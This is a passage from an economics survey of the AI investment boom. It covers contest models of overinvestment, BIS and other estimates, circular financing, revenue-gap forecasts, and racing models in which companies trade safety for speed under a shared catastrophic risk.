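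A can avoid this by replacing its capacity before it wears out, as the economists Curtis Eaton and Richard Lipsey showed in 1980. Suppose a rival will stay away only if A's equipment always has at least two years left. If the equipment lasts five years, A has to replace it every three, which raises its yearly cost by two-thirds. If it lasts 30 years, replacing it every 28 years raises the cost by only 7%. Chips can still deter rivals in principle, but deterrence raises their yearly cost by a much larger share than it does for a chemical plant.

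Chips are also a weak commitment because their owner can put them to other uses. Hogendorn similarly distinguishes between assets that can and cannot be redeployed in railways and telecoms. A railway company could move its locomotives to another route, but not its track. A bankrupt railway usually resumed business with less debt and the same track, so competitors could not expect bankruptcy to remove it. AI chips are closer to the locomotives. SpaceX, for example, rents its chips to Anthropic, a competitor.

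Sites and power connections last longer, but they don't reserve a market the way railway track between two cities did. Data centres that train models can be far from their users, so a rival can build elsewhere. A company that holds a site hurts rivals mainly by securing scarce electricity before they do.

Early capacity may still win customers who stay after the chips are out of date. Long contracts and switching costs would help keep them, but OpenRouter's customers leave within months. Preemption is therefore most likely to be profitable with large businesses that have built their systems around one company's models.

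## Estimates of overinvestment in AI

The bankrupt companies and unused cables left by the fibre boom showed that it had gone too far. The AI boom has not ended, so economists have to judge whether it is excessive by comparing the spending with an estimate of the best amount. The most detailed attempt so far treats the buildout as a *contest*, a competition in which every firm pays its costs but only one or a few win the prize.

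### What firms spend to win a prize

In the simplest contest, N equal firms compete for a prize worth V, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If a firm spends *x* and its rivals spend *R* between them, its expected profit is

V × *x* / (*x* + *R*) − *x*

Spending one more unit costs 1 and raises the firm's expected winnings by V × *R* / (*x* + *R*)². The firm stops where the two are equal. All the firms are alike, so *R* is (N − 1) × *x*, and each one spends

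*x* = (N − 1) × V / N²

Four firms chasing a prize of 100 spend 18.75 each, or 75 in all. Each wins 25 on average, which leaves an average profit of 6.25. Two firms would spend 50 in all, and ten firms would spend 90.

Suppose firms spend a total of 75 competing for a prize worth 100, and the prize is the same size whatever they spend. Almost all of this spending is wasted from society's point of view, because one firm could have produced the same prize by spending a token amount. Yet the firms earn an average return of a third on their money, so good profits don't rule out overinvestment.

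Sharing the prize doesn't always reduce spending. If the firms divide the 100 in proportion to their spending, the formula is the same, so each still spends 18.75 but takes less risk. Spending falls if there are several equal places to win. The method Derek Clark and Christian Riis published in 1996 gives total spending of 58 when four firms compete for two prizes of 50, and 36 when they compete for three prizes of 33. Spending also falls if it has less effect on who wins. If a firm that outspends a rival two to one is only 1.4 times as likely to win, instead of twice as likely, the four firms spend 37.5 in total.

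Real competitors are unequal, which limits how many take part. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Dimitri, 2018) models a race in which every team pays for its research whether or not it wins. If there is a single winner, only the most competitive teams enter.

### When spending also enlarges the market

Data centres help decide which firm wins, but they also produce services that customers use. To allow for this, let the industry's revenue be 20 times the square root of its total spending. Revenue follows a square root if a 1% cut in price raises sales by about 2%. The firms again divide the revenue in proportion to their spending.

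| Who decides | Total spending | Customers pay | Firms' profit | Customers' own gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Two rivals | 225 | 300 | 75 | 300 | 375 |
| Four rivals | 306 | 350 | 44 | 350 | 394 |
| A planner who counts everyone | 400 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 400 |

Customers' own gain is the value they get beyond what they pay. With this demand curve it happens to equal what they pay.

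Four rivals overinvest relative to what would maximize their combined profit, spending about three times as much, because each counts the customers it takes from the others as a gain. But they still spend about a quarter less than would be best for everyone, because extra capacity lowers prices and customers keep that benefit.

How much firms overinvest also depends on demand. If a 1% price cut raises sales by 5%, four rivals spend 2.4 times the amount that would maximize their combined profit. If it raises sales by only 1.5%, they spend four times that amount, because extra capacity then mostly lowers the price.

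All the money in the table buys something that customers can use. Spending by rival companies on developing near-identical models is more like competing for the fixed prize, and much of it is wasted whichever goal we choose. AI companies spend money in both ways. The new models that take up much of Anthropic's compute are partly better products and partly a way to win customers from OpenAI and Google.

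### The BIS estimate

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models the AI boom as a contest that unfolds over time, in which a few dominant firms take most of the market. The firms can fund their investment with debt and circular financing. The paper sets the model's values using company accounts and disclosed deals.

In the BIS paper's baseline, described there as conservative, the firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. Where demand responds less to price, they invest about three times as much. Hsiao (2026), in *The AI investment race is building its own bust, BIS paper warns*, summarised this as technology giants overbuilding by roughly half. The figure comes from a model, so it doesn't mean that a third of existing data centres are surplus.

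BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) includes a chart from the same work showing how the industry's surplus changes as total AI capital spending for 2025–30 rises from $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion. It compares a scenario in which AI earns its full expected revenue with one in which AI is half as productive as expected and some of the financing collapses. The surplus shrinks as spending rises, and it can become negative in the second scenario.

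These results depend heavily on several assumptions, including the chart's definition of surplus as revenue minus capital spending and debt service. This definition leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay. In the example above, leaving out this gain turned a shortfall of a quarter into a threefold excess. If the efficient amount behind the 1.5 also leaves it out, the figure measures lost profit more than lost benefit to society.

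Estimates of overinvestment also depend on the number of winners. Rungcharoenkitkul assumes a few dominant positions, whereas Funcas' *The AI Gold Rush* (2026) expects several companies to succeed, as in cloud computing. Having several winners would make the contest less intense, although Funcas adds that only companies able to sustain massive investment can compete, which gives them a reason to spend. In a bare contest between four firms, investment is at least 2.1 times the level that is best for the firms, regardless of how demand responds, so the baseline of 1.5 already describes a milder race.

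Zhang and colleagues, who measured how quickly models lose market share, reached the opposite conclusion about the race to develop models. They estimate that the profit a new model takes from rivals is about three-quarters of the benefit its users get beyond what they pay. If users gain 100, rivals lose 75, so society gains 25 beyond what the model's maker earns. Companies would then have too little reason to develop models.

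This result holds companies' strategies fixed, so it leaves out rivals that respond to a release with their own. It also uses *logit demand*, a standard formula in which every new product is some customers' favourite, which tends to build in a gain from each extra model. Zhang and colleagues studied models and Rungcharoenkitkul studied investment in the whole buildout, so both could be right. But they disagree about whether companies do too much or too little, and much of that disagreement comes from how each counts the gain to users.

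### Why a larger boom ends worse

Rungcharoenkitkul's conclusions about a bust depend less on the efficient amount of investment. The more the firms have built, the more revenue they need, so a given disappointment does more damage. In his model, the boom can last only if the technology performs strongly.

Debt makes this worse by forcing companies to sell chips. If a company's chips fall in value from 100 to 80 and its lenders cap its debt at 70% of the chips' value, it may owe no more than 56. If it owes 60, it must sell chips worth about 13 and repay that much debt. If it owes 70, it must sell about 47, more than three times as much. AI chips are specialised, so the likely buyers are other AI companies, which are probably selling too. Prices then fall further, and companies that were within their lenders' limits may now exceed them.

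Firms in the model also use debt and circular financing to commit early and get a head start. This makes a bust more likely because they give up the option to wait for better information.

One firm's failure can spread through these links, especially when a few firms are at the centre of the network. For example, a chip maker that loses money on one failed AI developer may be unable to keep financing its other customers.

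In *Circular relationships among AI firms*, Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026) found that other AI firms supplied 55% of the money invested in AI firms between 2021 and 2025. Of the deals in which one AI firm invested in another, 16% also involved a supply relationship between the two, and these circular deals made up 46% of the total value. The average circular deal was about 4.5 times as large as the average non-circular one. They also give ordinary reasons for such deals. A buyer can secure scarce supplies, and a supplier knows more about its customer's prospects than an outside lender does.

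In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) of the BIS judged the risks to financial stability moderate, provided that AI companies meet high earnings expectations. The BIS annual report's assessment is more pessimistic, partly because the terms of many deals are poorly disclosed and companies may have pledged the same asset to several lenders. It also points to risks from construction contractors that depend on the hyperscalers and have weaker balance sheets.

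The report compares AI with the canal, railway, 1920s and dotcom booms, each of which ended in a recession. These booms are famous largely because they ended badly, so they are a poor guide to how often investment booms end that way. They are better evidence of what can happen when a useful technology attracts too much money.

### Signs that demand is real

The data centre property market shows no sign of a glut yet. *重估算力大基建繁荣* (高, 2026) cites the property services firm JLL's estimate that vacancy in North American data centres has been about 1% since late 2024. Tenants have already leased 92% of the capacity under construction in the United States and 82% in Europe. By contrast, the telecom companies of the 1990s laid cable before they had customers for it.

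Anthropic's rapid growth, the high price of compute at short notice and Samsung's full memory lines suggest that the industry has not yet built too much for current customers. If it had, it would have spare capacity and falling prices.

These figures describe demand today, but the claim of overinvestment is mostly about capacity that will open later. A tenant can also sign a lease without having customers of its own. If an AI developer rents a data centre to train a model that nobody buys, the vacancy rate stays at 1%.

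The signs are also less independent than they look. A developer's order for compute leads to a lease for a cloud company, then an order for a chip maker, then one for a memory maker. All four companies report strong demand, but they all depend on the developer's forecast.

### Do orders in a shortage overstate demand?

Buyers have a reason to order more than they need when a supplier rations its output. Suppose ten customers need 12 units each, and a supplier with 100 units divides them in proportion to orders. If every customer orders 12, each gets 10. A customer that orders 15 while the rest order 12 gets the 12 it needs. If everyone orders 15, each gets 10 again, and orders total 150 units, though customers need only 120. Once the supplier can deliver 120, customers cancel the other 30.

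Take-or-pay contracts mostly prevent this kind of false order, but firms can still sign them based on optimistic forecasts. The BIS also warns that shortages may increase overinvestment, as firms lock in capacity and become more exposed to a fall in demand.

Money from suppliers also inflates some orders. Takshashila's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) reports that when Nvidia said it would invest in OpenAI, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, acknowledged that most of the money would go back to Nvidia. Goldman Sachs estimated that circular arrangements could account for up to 15% of Nvidia's sales. That share is large enough to hurt in a slump, but at least 85% of the sales would still need another explanation.

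### Forecasts of a revenue gap

Cahn's "$600 billion question" of 2024 was an early estimate of how much revenue AI would need each year to justify the spending on data centres. Cahn doubled Nvidia's yearly chip sales, then about $150 billion, to cover the rest of the data centre, and doubled the result again so that the companies using the chips could make a 50% margin. AI was earning far less than $600 billion a year at the time.

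The amounts are now much larger. Goldman Sachs expects annual AI-related capital spending to rise from about $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, according to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026). If spending rises in a straight line, it will total about $7 trillion over those six years. Cahn's question of how much revenue the spending requires can be answered with the earlier assumptions about AI: two-thirds of the money buys hardware that lasts five years, the rest buys buildings and power connections that last 25, and investors want a 10% return. Owners would then need about $1.4 trillion in revenue a year by 2032, plus enough to cover electricity and staff.

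If AI companies spend 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, customers would have to spend about $2.4 trillion a year on AI, which is 35 times Anthropic's current annualized revenue. The whole industry earns more than Anthropic, so its revenue would have to roughly double every year for five years, or a little less. Recent growth has been much faster than that, but few industries have kept up such a pace from so large a base. The calculation also somewhat overstates the revenue needed, since part of the capacity improves the hyperscalers' search and advertising businesses and isn't counted as AI revenue.

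In *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) think it most likely that models will stop improving much and customers will find it hard to switch, so the richest groups of companies will keep their lead even when better products appear. Both premises look weak at the end of 2026, given how quickly OpenRouter's customers leave leading models for newer ones.

Pat Tschosik, a strategist at the investment research firm NDR, forecasts a correction in data centre investment, not a collapse. According to 高, he thinks the buildout of training capacity is in its late stages, while demand for running models has further to grow. His base case is that the correction lasts until that demand takes over. His team finds that productivity gains follow technology spending by about five years, but he expects investors to lose patience in about two.

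### When confidence pays for the buildout

These forecasts treat revenue as independent of investors' optimism. Ricardo Caballero of MIT asks whether that optimism could help to produce the revenue. His paper *Speculative-Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026) describes an economy that can end up with either little AI capital or a lot, and that can move from the first outcome to the second only through high share prices.

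The model relies on two effects of automation. First, each extra machine normally earns less than the one before, but AI can do workers' tasks, so adding it is like adding workers, and returns hold steady until companies run out of tasks to automate. Second, automation moves income from workers, who in the model spend everything they earn, to owners, who save a larger share as they get richer. As saving rises, investors accept lower returns.

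The numbers below are invented to fit Caballero's formulas. The last column includes an allowance for capital wearing out at 5% a year.

| Capital stock | What capital earns | What investors require |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.0% | 15.2% |
| 6.6 | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| 10 | 12.0% | 14.1% |
| 25 | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 50 | 12.0% | 10.1% |
| 70 | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 90 | 7.9% | 8.7% |

The economy can settle at 6.6 or 70. The columns also match at 25, but any small move from there leads further away. Between 6.6 and 25, new capital earns less than investors require, so they ordinarily have no reason to add capital to an economy at 6.6.

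The economy can still reach 70 if investors expect it to. Because required returns would be lower there, they pay more for existing capital today, and the high price makes it profitable to build more. As the capital stock grows, owners become richer and save more, and required returns fall as expected. If investors lose confidence halfway, prices drop, building stops, and capital wears out until the economy is back at 6.6, so the crash is self-fulfilling too.

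At 70, output is nearly five times as high as at 6.6. Wages are about 60% higher, but workers' share of income falls from a half to a sixth. On this account, high AI valuations need not be a bubble in the usual sense, because the growth they finance can justify them, but they are still fragile.

In Caballero's example, the outcome at 70 would disappear if borrowing costs rose by two percentage points or if capital wore out at 7% a year instead of 5%. No amount of confidence could then sustain the boom. Short-lived chips push the economy in this direction. If a unit of AI capital did twice as much work, the outcome at 6.6 would disappear instead, and the economy would reach the higher one without depending on confidence.

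The path also depends on how quickly companies can build. If they could expand almost at once, prices would never rise far above the cost of building. If expansion were very slow, prices would have to rise implausibly high.

In both this version and the earlier *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), Caballero calls this a "possibility argument" and does not claim that today's prices fit it. The argument is useful because it shows that a crash wouldn't prove the investment foolish, since a loss of confidence could also cause a crash in an economy that would otherwise have reached the better outcome. But the model has no rival firms, so it can't show whether they are building twice what they need.

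The shift of income towards owners could also weaken the boom. In Rungcharoenkitkul's *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (2026), workers who lose income buy less, so the market for what AI produces shrinks and companies stop investing in further automation. The BIS annual report shows a simulation in which growth first rises and then drops below its usual 2% a year. Interest rates in this scenario rise at first and fall later, much as they do on Caballero's successful path, so falling rates would be poor evidence of which path the economy is on.

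### Telling overinvestment from building for growth

Tschosik names three ways the boom could end and attaches public indicators to each.

| Possible ending | Earlier case | What to watch | Reading in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much supply | 1999 | vacancy, construction times, chip rental prices | vacancy about 1%, construction still takes 2–5 years |
| Falling demand | 2022 | cloud sales growth against capital spending growth | hyperscalers' spending rising by up to 80% |
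| Money runs out | 2008 | capital spending as a share of operating cash flow | about 70% for the hyperscalers in July, near 100% for Amazon |

He finds that investors usually react badly when capital spending grows more than 1.5 times as fast as sales. With spending up 80%, cloud sales would have to grow by about 53% to stay within that limit. The rule describes how share prices react and is based on a handful of episodes. A company building for demand two years away would break it even if its forecast were right.

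The cash flow indicator has changed since July, and by late October it was above 100% for Alphabet and Meta. Tschosik expected investors to become less supportive at that level. Anthropic could still sell its shares in November, so funding was still available to the strongest companies.

Rental prices are the most informative of his indicators, since busy chips can still lose money. The servers in the earlier example, which cost $40 million per megawatt and earn $20 million in their first year, return 10% a year over six years if rents fall by about 35% annually. If rents fall faster, the owner earns less, and still has to pay for the building. The rent a chip earns when its first contract ends is the useful figure, since prices in long contracts reflect what buyers feared when they signed.

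A steep fall in rents would show that investors had paid too much, but not that society had overinvested, because cheaper compute benefits its users, as cheap bandwidth did after the fibre bust. In the four-rival example, a planner who counts everyone's gains and losses would choose a level of spending at which the firms make no profit.

High returns don't settle whether AI companies are overinvesting either, as the fixed-prize contest showed. How the companies use their compute is better evidence of whether they are building too much for society. If they have to turn away paying customers, and use a growing share of their chips to serve customers, more capacity is probably enlarging the market. If they keep using most of their compute to develop new models that rivals match within weeks, they are closer to the four firms that spend 75 to divide a prize of 100.

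## Racing models in which a disaster hits every firm

Companies in the contests described so far risk only wasting money, but AI companies may be risking more. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A disaster on that scale would hit the company that caused it, its rivals and everyone else. Several economists have added a shared loss of this kind to racing models, and they disagree about whether it would make companies more careful.

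### Trading safety for speed

Most of this work goes back to a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford University report that became a journal article in 2016. In the model, teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, builds the AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with 70% probability and causes a disaster with 30%.

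A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. *Enmity* measures how much it minds losing. With full enmity, a rival's success is worth 0 to the team, the same as a disaster, and with half enmity it is worth 0.5.

A team that cuts its safety slightly is a little more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster when it would have won anyway. A team with many rivals would rarely have won anyway, so it cuts safety more. The table applies the model's formulas with a maximum capability of 2.

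| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | full | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | full | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | half | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | half | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The percentages are the chance of a disaster. More information raises that chance because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When teams have full information, the leader's safety level depends on its lead. With full enmity, a team that is 0.3 ahead of the next one chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it chose a higher level, the second team would find it worthwhile to take more risk and overtake it. A lead of 1 or more allows full safety, so closer races are more dangerous.

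Adding teams can lower the risk of a disaster if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner of a larger field is more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to take risks. With a maximum capability of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of a disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

These teams are more careful when a disaster would be worse, because losing to a rival then looks better by comparison. This amounts to lowering the enmity between them. But each team chooses its safety level only once and only one AI is ever built, whereas companies that release models every few months can respond to each other.

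### Why a larger disaster may not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached the opposite conclusion about the size of the disaster. Two players, which could be companies or countries, each decide when to launch an AI that outperforms people at every mental task. The first to launch takes the whole prize. Let *V* be the prize, *I* the cost of launching, *p* the probability that the system is safe, and *D* what a disaster costs each player. The expected payoffs are

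leader: *p* × *V* − (1 − *p*) × *D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *p*) × *D*

The follower suffers the disaster too, so the loss *D* appears in both players' payoffs. A player launches once leading is better than following. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's cancels *D* and leaves *p* × *V* − *I*.

Suppose launching costs 10, the prize is 20 and the system is safe with 90% probability. If a disaster costs each player 1,000, the leader expects to lose 92 and the follower 100, so each would rather launch than follow. If the disaster costs each player 10,000, they expect to lose 992 and 1,000, and launching is still better by 8.

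| What a disaster costs each player | Prize at which a player launches | Prize at which launching pays for that player | Prize at which it pays for the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 122 | 233 |

Tan calls the range between the second and third columns the "suicide region", where players launch even though they expect a loss from doing so. Tan subtracts the two thresholds in the wrong order when measuring this range, but it does widen as the disaster grows. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, greater destruction makes a first strike less attractive, because a country that holds back can expect to survive.

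Smaller AI disasters might act as "warning shots" that frighten people into slowing down. Tan concludes that a warning shot doesn't change when players launch if it only convinces them that *D* is larger than they thought.

### When holding back changes the risk

The loss cancels because the leader and the follower face the same chance of a disaster. If one player holds back, its rival immediately launches an equally dangerous system, so the risk does not fall. The result changes if the rival would not launch immediately or if its system would be more or less dangerous.

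Suppose that if both players wait a year, safety research raises the probability of a safe system from 90% to 95%, and each then has an even chance of being the one to launch. Ignoring interest, each expects a payoff of 4.5 − 0.05 × *D* from waiting and 8 − 0.1 × *D* from launching now. Waiting is better if *D* is above 70, so the severity of the disaster does matter to a player that trusts its rival to wait.

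In a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, mutual restraint is likewise stable once the loss from a disaster exceeds the gain from being first. Tan replies that their model describes players who have not yet started to race, whereas in his the rival is already racing. The two models differ on whether a player can expect its rival to wait.

The players might also differ in how safe their systems are. The gain from leading then includes an extra term, *D* multiplied by the difference between the leader's probability of safety and its rival's. If *D* is 1,000, a player that believes its system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 85% chance gains 50 from leading, so it would launch even without a prize. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified racing in roughly this way. The same term discourages a player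 from racing if it knows its system is less safe. But if each player believes its own system is safer, a larger disaster makes both hurry.

Finally, both players might launch. If a rival will launch whatever a firm does, and each launch carries an independent 10% risk of disaster, launching too raises the total risk from 10% to 19%. With *D* at 1,000, the added risk gives the firm an expected loss of 90, far more than the prize of 20. AI companies already sell competing systems side by side, so this case may fit them better than a single launch that ends the race.

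The winner-takes-all prize is also very different from today's market, where leading models soon lose most of their market share to newer ones. Tan's assumption applies to a future system powerful enough to give its owner lasting control.

### Liability and sharing the prize

Tan proposes two remedies that each change the difference between leading and following. One is a liability that only the leader pays. The liability must equal twice *D* for the leader to wait as long as is best for the two players together, because a disaster harms both. With *D* at 100, a liability of 200 raises the launch threshold from 11 to 33.

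Nobody could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and after the worst kind no court would be left to enforce payment. Tan therefore suggests that companies deposit money before launching and lose the deposit if they launch without an independent safety certificate, even if no disaster follows. He thinks this would be most useful for severe but survivable disasters.

The formula for twice *D* assumes that the leader pays only after a disaster. A penalty charged on every uncertified launch can be much smaller. In the example, a penalty of 20 has the same effect as a liability of 200 that falls due one time in ten. The penalty's effect on safety depends on the certifier, because a company with a certificate pays nothing however dangerous its system is.

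The other remedy is to give the follower part of the prize, for example through a *windfall clause*, a promise to share extreme profits from AI. For the leader to wait long enough, the follower must get a third of the prize when *D* is 100 and 48% when *D* is 1,000. If the follower gets half, neither player gains by going first. Each would then rather let the other pay for the launch, so a safe and useful system might arrive late. Tan accepts this because the world can recover from a delay. It is unclear who would enforce the promise, since the winner in his model dominates everyone else, including the governments that would have to collect.

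### Restraint between two firms

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances on its own at a slower, steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

This example uses invented numbers and a version of the model in which the risk of disaster is constant. Developing at full speed raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 40% a year and lowers its rival's at 30%, so profits grow by 10% a year if both race. Safety research moves at half of full speed. If both firms develop only as fast as safety research, their profits grow by 5% a year and they face no risk. Both therefore prefer this to racing if the risk is above 5% a year.

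| Yearly risk while ahead of safety research | What can last |
|---|---|
| below 5% | both firms race |
| 5–20% | both race, or both keep pace with safety research |
| above 20% | both keep pace, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

Pacing can last without a contract because each firm expects that if it speeds up, the other will start racing. Racing can also last in the middle range, because a firm that slows down alone only lets its rival catch up, and the risk then returns. When the risk is above 20%, a firm in the lead gains by slowing down even if its rival never does, because going at half speed costs it 20 points of profit growth and removes a larger risk.

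Faster safety research makes any given level of capability safer. It also makes restraint easier to sustain, because pacing slows growth less. If safety research moved at 80% of full speed, the two limits in the table would fall from 5% to 2% and from 20% to 8%.

The firms in this model care only about their profits. Below 5% they race even if a disaster would also kill millions of people, so the lower limit does not show what is best for society. If the firms start far ahead of safety research, they keep racing, because a pause long enough for the research to catch up would cost them too much.

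### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay before a firm's progress becomes visible and starts to affect profits and risk. A firm that breaks an understanding with its rival gets a head start before the rival can respond. In the example, it gains half a year of development for every year its progress stays hidden.

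With the same numbers, pacing survives a delay of up to about 8 months if the yearly risk is 6%, 2 years if it is 8%, and 3.3 years if it is 10%. Above 20%, it survives any delay. Secrecy does most harm where the firms have only a weak reason to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies, such as the non-profit METR, could shorten the delay.

### Doubt about the rival

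At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both indicated they would favour slowing down if their competitors did too. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask how far two firms in this position would go before stopping.

A firm that stops in this model can't restart, and the danger ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, but they usually go further than a firm with no rival would. In one of the paper's examples, the rivals stop after about 3.5 units of development and a firm with no active rival stops after 1.9. The rivals stop because, beyond a certain point, the extra profit from continuing doesn't justify the extra risk, and each knows that the other will see it stop and follow.

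If a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a delay, each firm would like the other to stop first, and the end of the race becomes a war of attrition like the one between memory makers. But endless racing is possible only if the delay is very long: more than 6.7 years on average, with the profit figures used above and a 50% annual risk of disaster.

Doubt about the rival does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks the other may be reckless and never stop. The table shows, for the same firms, how likely each must think it is that the other is willing to stop before it will stop itself.

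| Average time before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Both certainly race if that likelihood is below | Endless racing is no longer an equilibrium above |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 years | 39% | 57% |
| 2.5 years | 43% | 46% |
| 2 years | 40% | 40% |
| 6 months | 20% | 20% |
| 1 month | 15% | 15% |

Learning sooner that a rival has stopped can make firms more likely to race. In one example, two firms each put the likelihood of disaster at 41%. If each firm learns that the other has stopped only after 3.3 years, they may agree to stop on the same day, but they may also race. With a delay of 2.5 years they certainly race, because each loses little by continuing until it learns that the other has stopped. With a delay of 2 years or less, a firm can gain by stopping first, since a willing rival will soon notice and follow.

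Even then, with a delay of six months and a likelihood of 50%, two firms that are both willing to stop have up to a 6% chance of racing forever.

The most important assumption here is that stopping is irreversible. Stopping first is much riskier for a firm that can never restart than for one that can resume as soon as it learns that its rival has carried on. Fudenberg and Koh defend the assumption by pointing to the cost of rebuilding teams and infrastructure.

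### Impatience, ignored harm and the contest

Companies may move too fast for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Gan (2026) tries to measure how much each reason contributes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three AI companies each decide how much of their compute goes into making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. The race runs from the point where AI automates the engineering side of AI research to the point where it surpasses the best human experts in every field.

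Gan takes the starting figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Companies that put half of their compute into capability research finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of a catastrophe. A shared rule that maximised their combined value would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%.

The calculation finds how much danger a month's delay must remove before a company accepts it. Under the common rule, the delay must cut the total danger by 0.25% to make up for getting paid a month later. A racing company requires another 0.5% because it ignores the danger to the other two companies, and another 7.5% because delay lowers its chance of winning the lead. It therefore accepts the delay only if the danger falls by 8.3%, about 33 times as much as under the common rule.

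| Situation | Compute used for capability research | Length | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No advantage from arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each company counts harm to the others but still competes | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest alone closes 63 points of the 69-point gap between the race and the common rule. If companies already counted the harm to each other, the gap would be only 27 points, and removing the contest would close it. The contest and the disregard for harm to others amplify each other, because a company that ignores most of the harm will take more risk for the same prize. Averaged over the two orders in which these causes can be removed, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

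These shares depend on the strength of the contest, which Gan sets so that racing companies put exactly half of their compute into capability research. That strength therefore includes any other reason for haste, such as managers' belief that a catastrophe is unlikely. The method fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because a month's delay then removes so little danger that impatience and the harm companies ignore would push them to that speed even without the contest. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5–10%, although he argues that the risk of a race at full speed should be higher than these general estimates.

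The results on restraint are less sensitive to this choice. If a single company adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of a catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as if the rule bound every company.

Requiring more safety work also reduces risk less than it seems to, because companies respond by doing more capability research. If every company must put 25% of its compute into safety instead of 5%, companies also raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute, and the chance of a catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. The extra compute for both comes from what they had used to serve customers. Real companies would find that much harder, because they would lose income that the model leaves out.

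Publishing all capability research immediately would slow the companies to the common pace, because nobody could get ahead. Gan calls this an ideal that real releases do not meet, since companies publish late, keep some work private and can't stop foreign rivals from using what they do publish.

### Cheaper compute and safety

A capacity race affects safety through the price of compute as well as through speed. If firms overbuild, compute gets cheaper, and they can afford more of everything, including safety research. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) asked whether cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely. In their model, firms buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and each firm has its own risk of causing a disaster that hits them all.

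The answer depends on how much harder safety becomes as systems improve. Suppose that performance and safety both grow with the square root of the compute spent on them, and that two identical firms start with a 36% chance that at least one causes a disaster. The figures below come from solving a version of the model in which a firm loses only its chance of the prize if there is a disaster.

| Effect of a 10% gain in performance on the odds of avoiding a disaster, with the same safety compute | Chance of a disaster after compute halves in price |
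|---|---|
| falls by 5% | 33% |
| falls by 9% | 36% |
| falls by 13% | 38% |

In the last row, firms respond to the lower price by doubling the compute they use for safety, while compute for performance rises by less than 80%. The danger still grows because the stronger systems need more than twice as much safety work. A growing safety budget is therefore weak evidence that a company's systems are getting safer.

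Jensen and colleagues think a significant trade-off between performance and safety is probably the more likely case, but nobody has measured it well. They cite evidence that performance follows a steady mathematical relationship with compute, but the evidence on safety comes from only a few benchmarks.

A government could also subsidise compute for only one firm. A small subsidy can raise the risk of disaster by intensifying the race. A very large one makes a disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured firm can spend its subsidised compute on safety. Where the trade-off is strong, subsidising the more productive firm works better than subsidising the weaker one, because narrowing the gap between them leads both to neglect safety.

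Subsidizing the more cautious firm works reliably only if that firm is much more cautious than its rivals. If the difference is small, the subsidy often makes things worse.

A subsidy for safety compute alone does better. Halving its price cuts the chance of a disaster from 36% to 31% (middle row of the table). The chance would have fallen to 29% if firms had not also bought 19% more compute for performance, which they do because a disaster is less likely to destroy the prize. Firms' own spending on safety falls by 9% because the subsidy replaces some of it. The same chips can do both kinds of work, so a government would have to check how firms used them.

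Jensen and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Han and colleagues in which taxing unsafe development and rewarding safe development can both reduce risk, but taxes can also hold back useful innovation.

### Where the models disagree

| Model | What a firm chooses | Does a worse disaster slow the race? | Does it help to know more about rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | one level of safety | yes | no |
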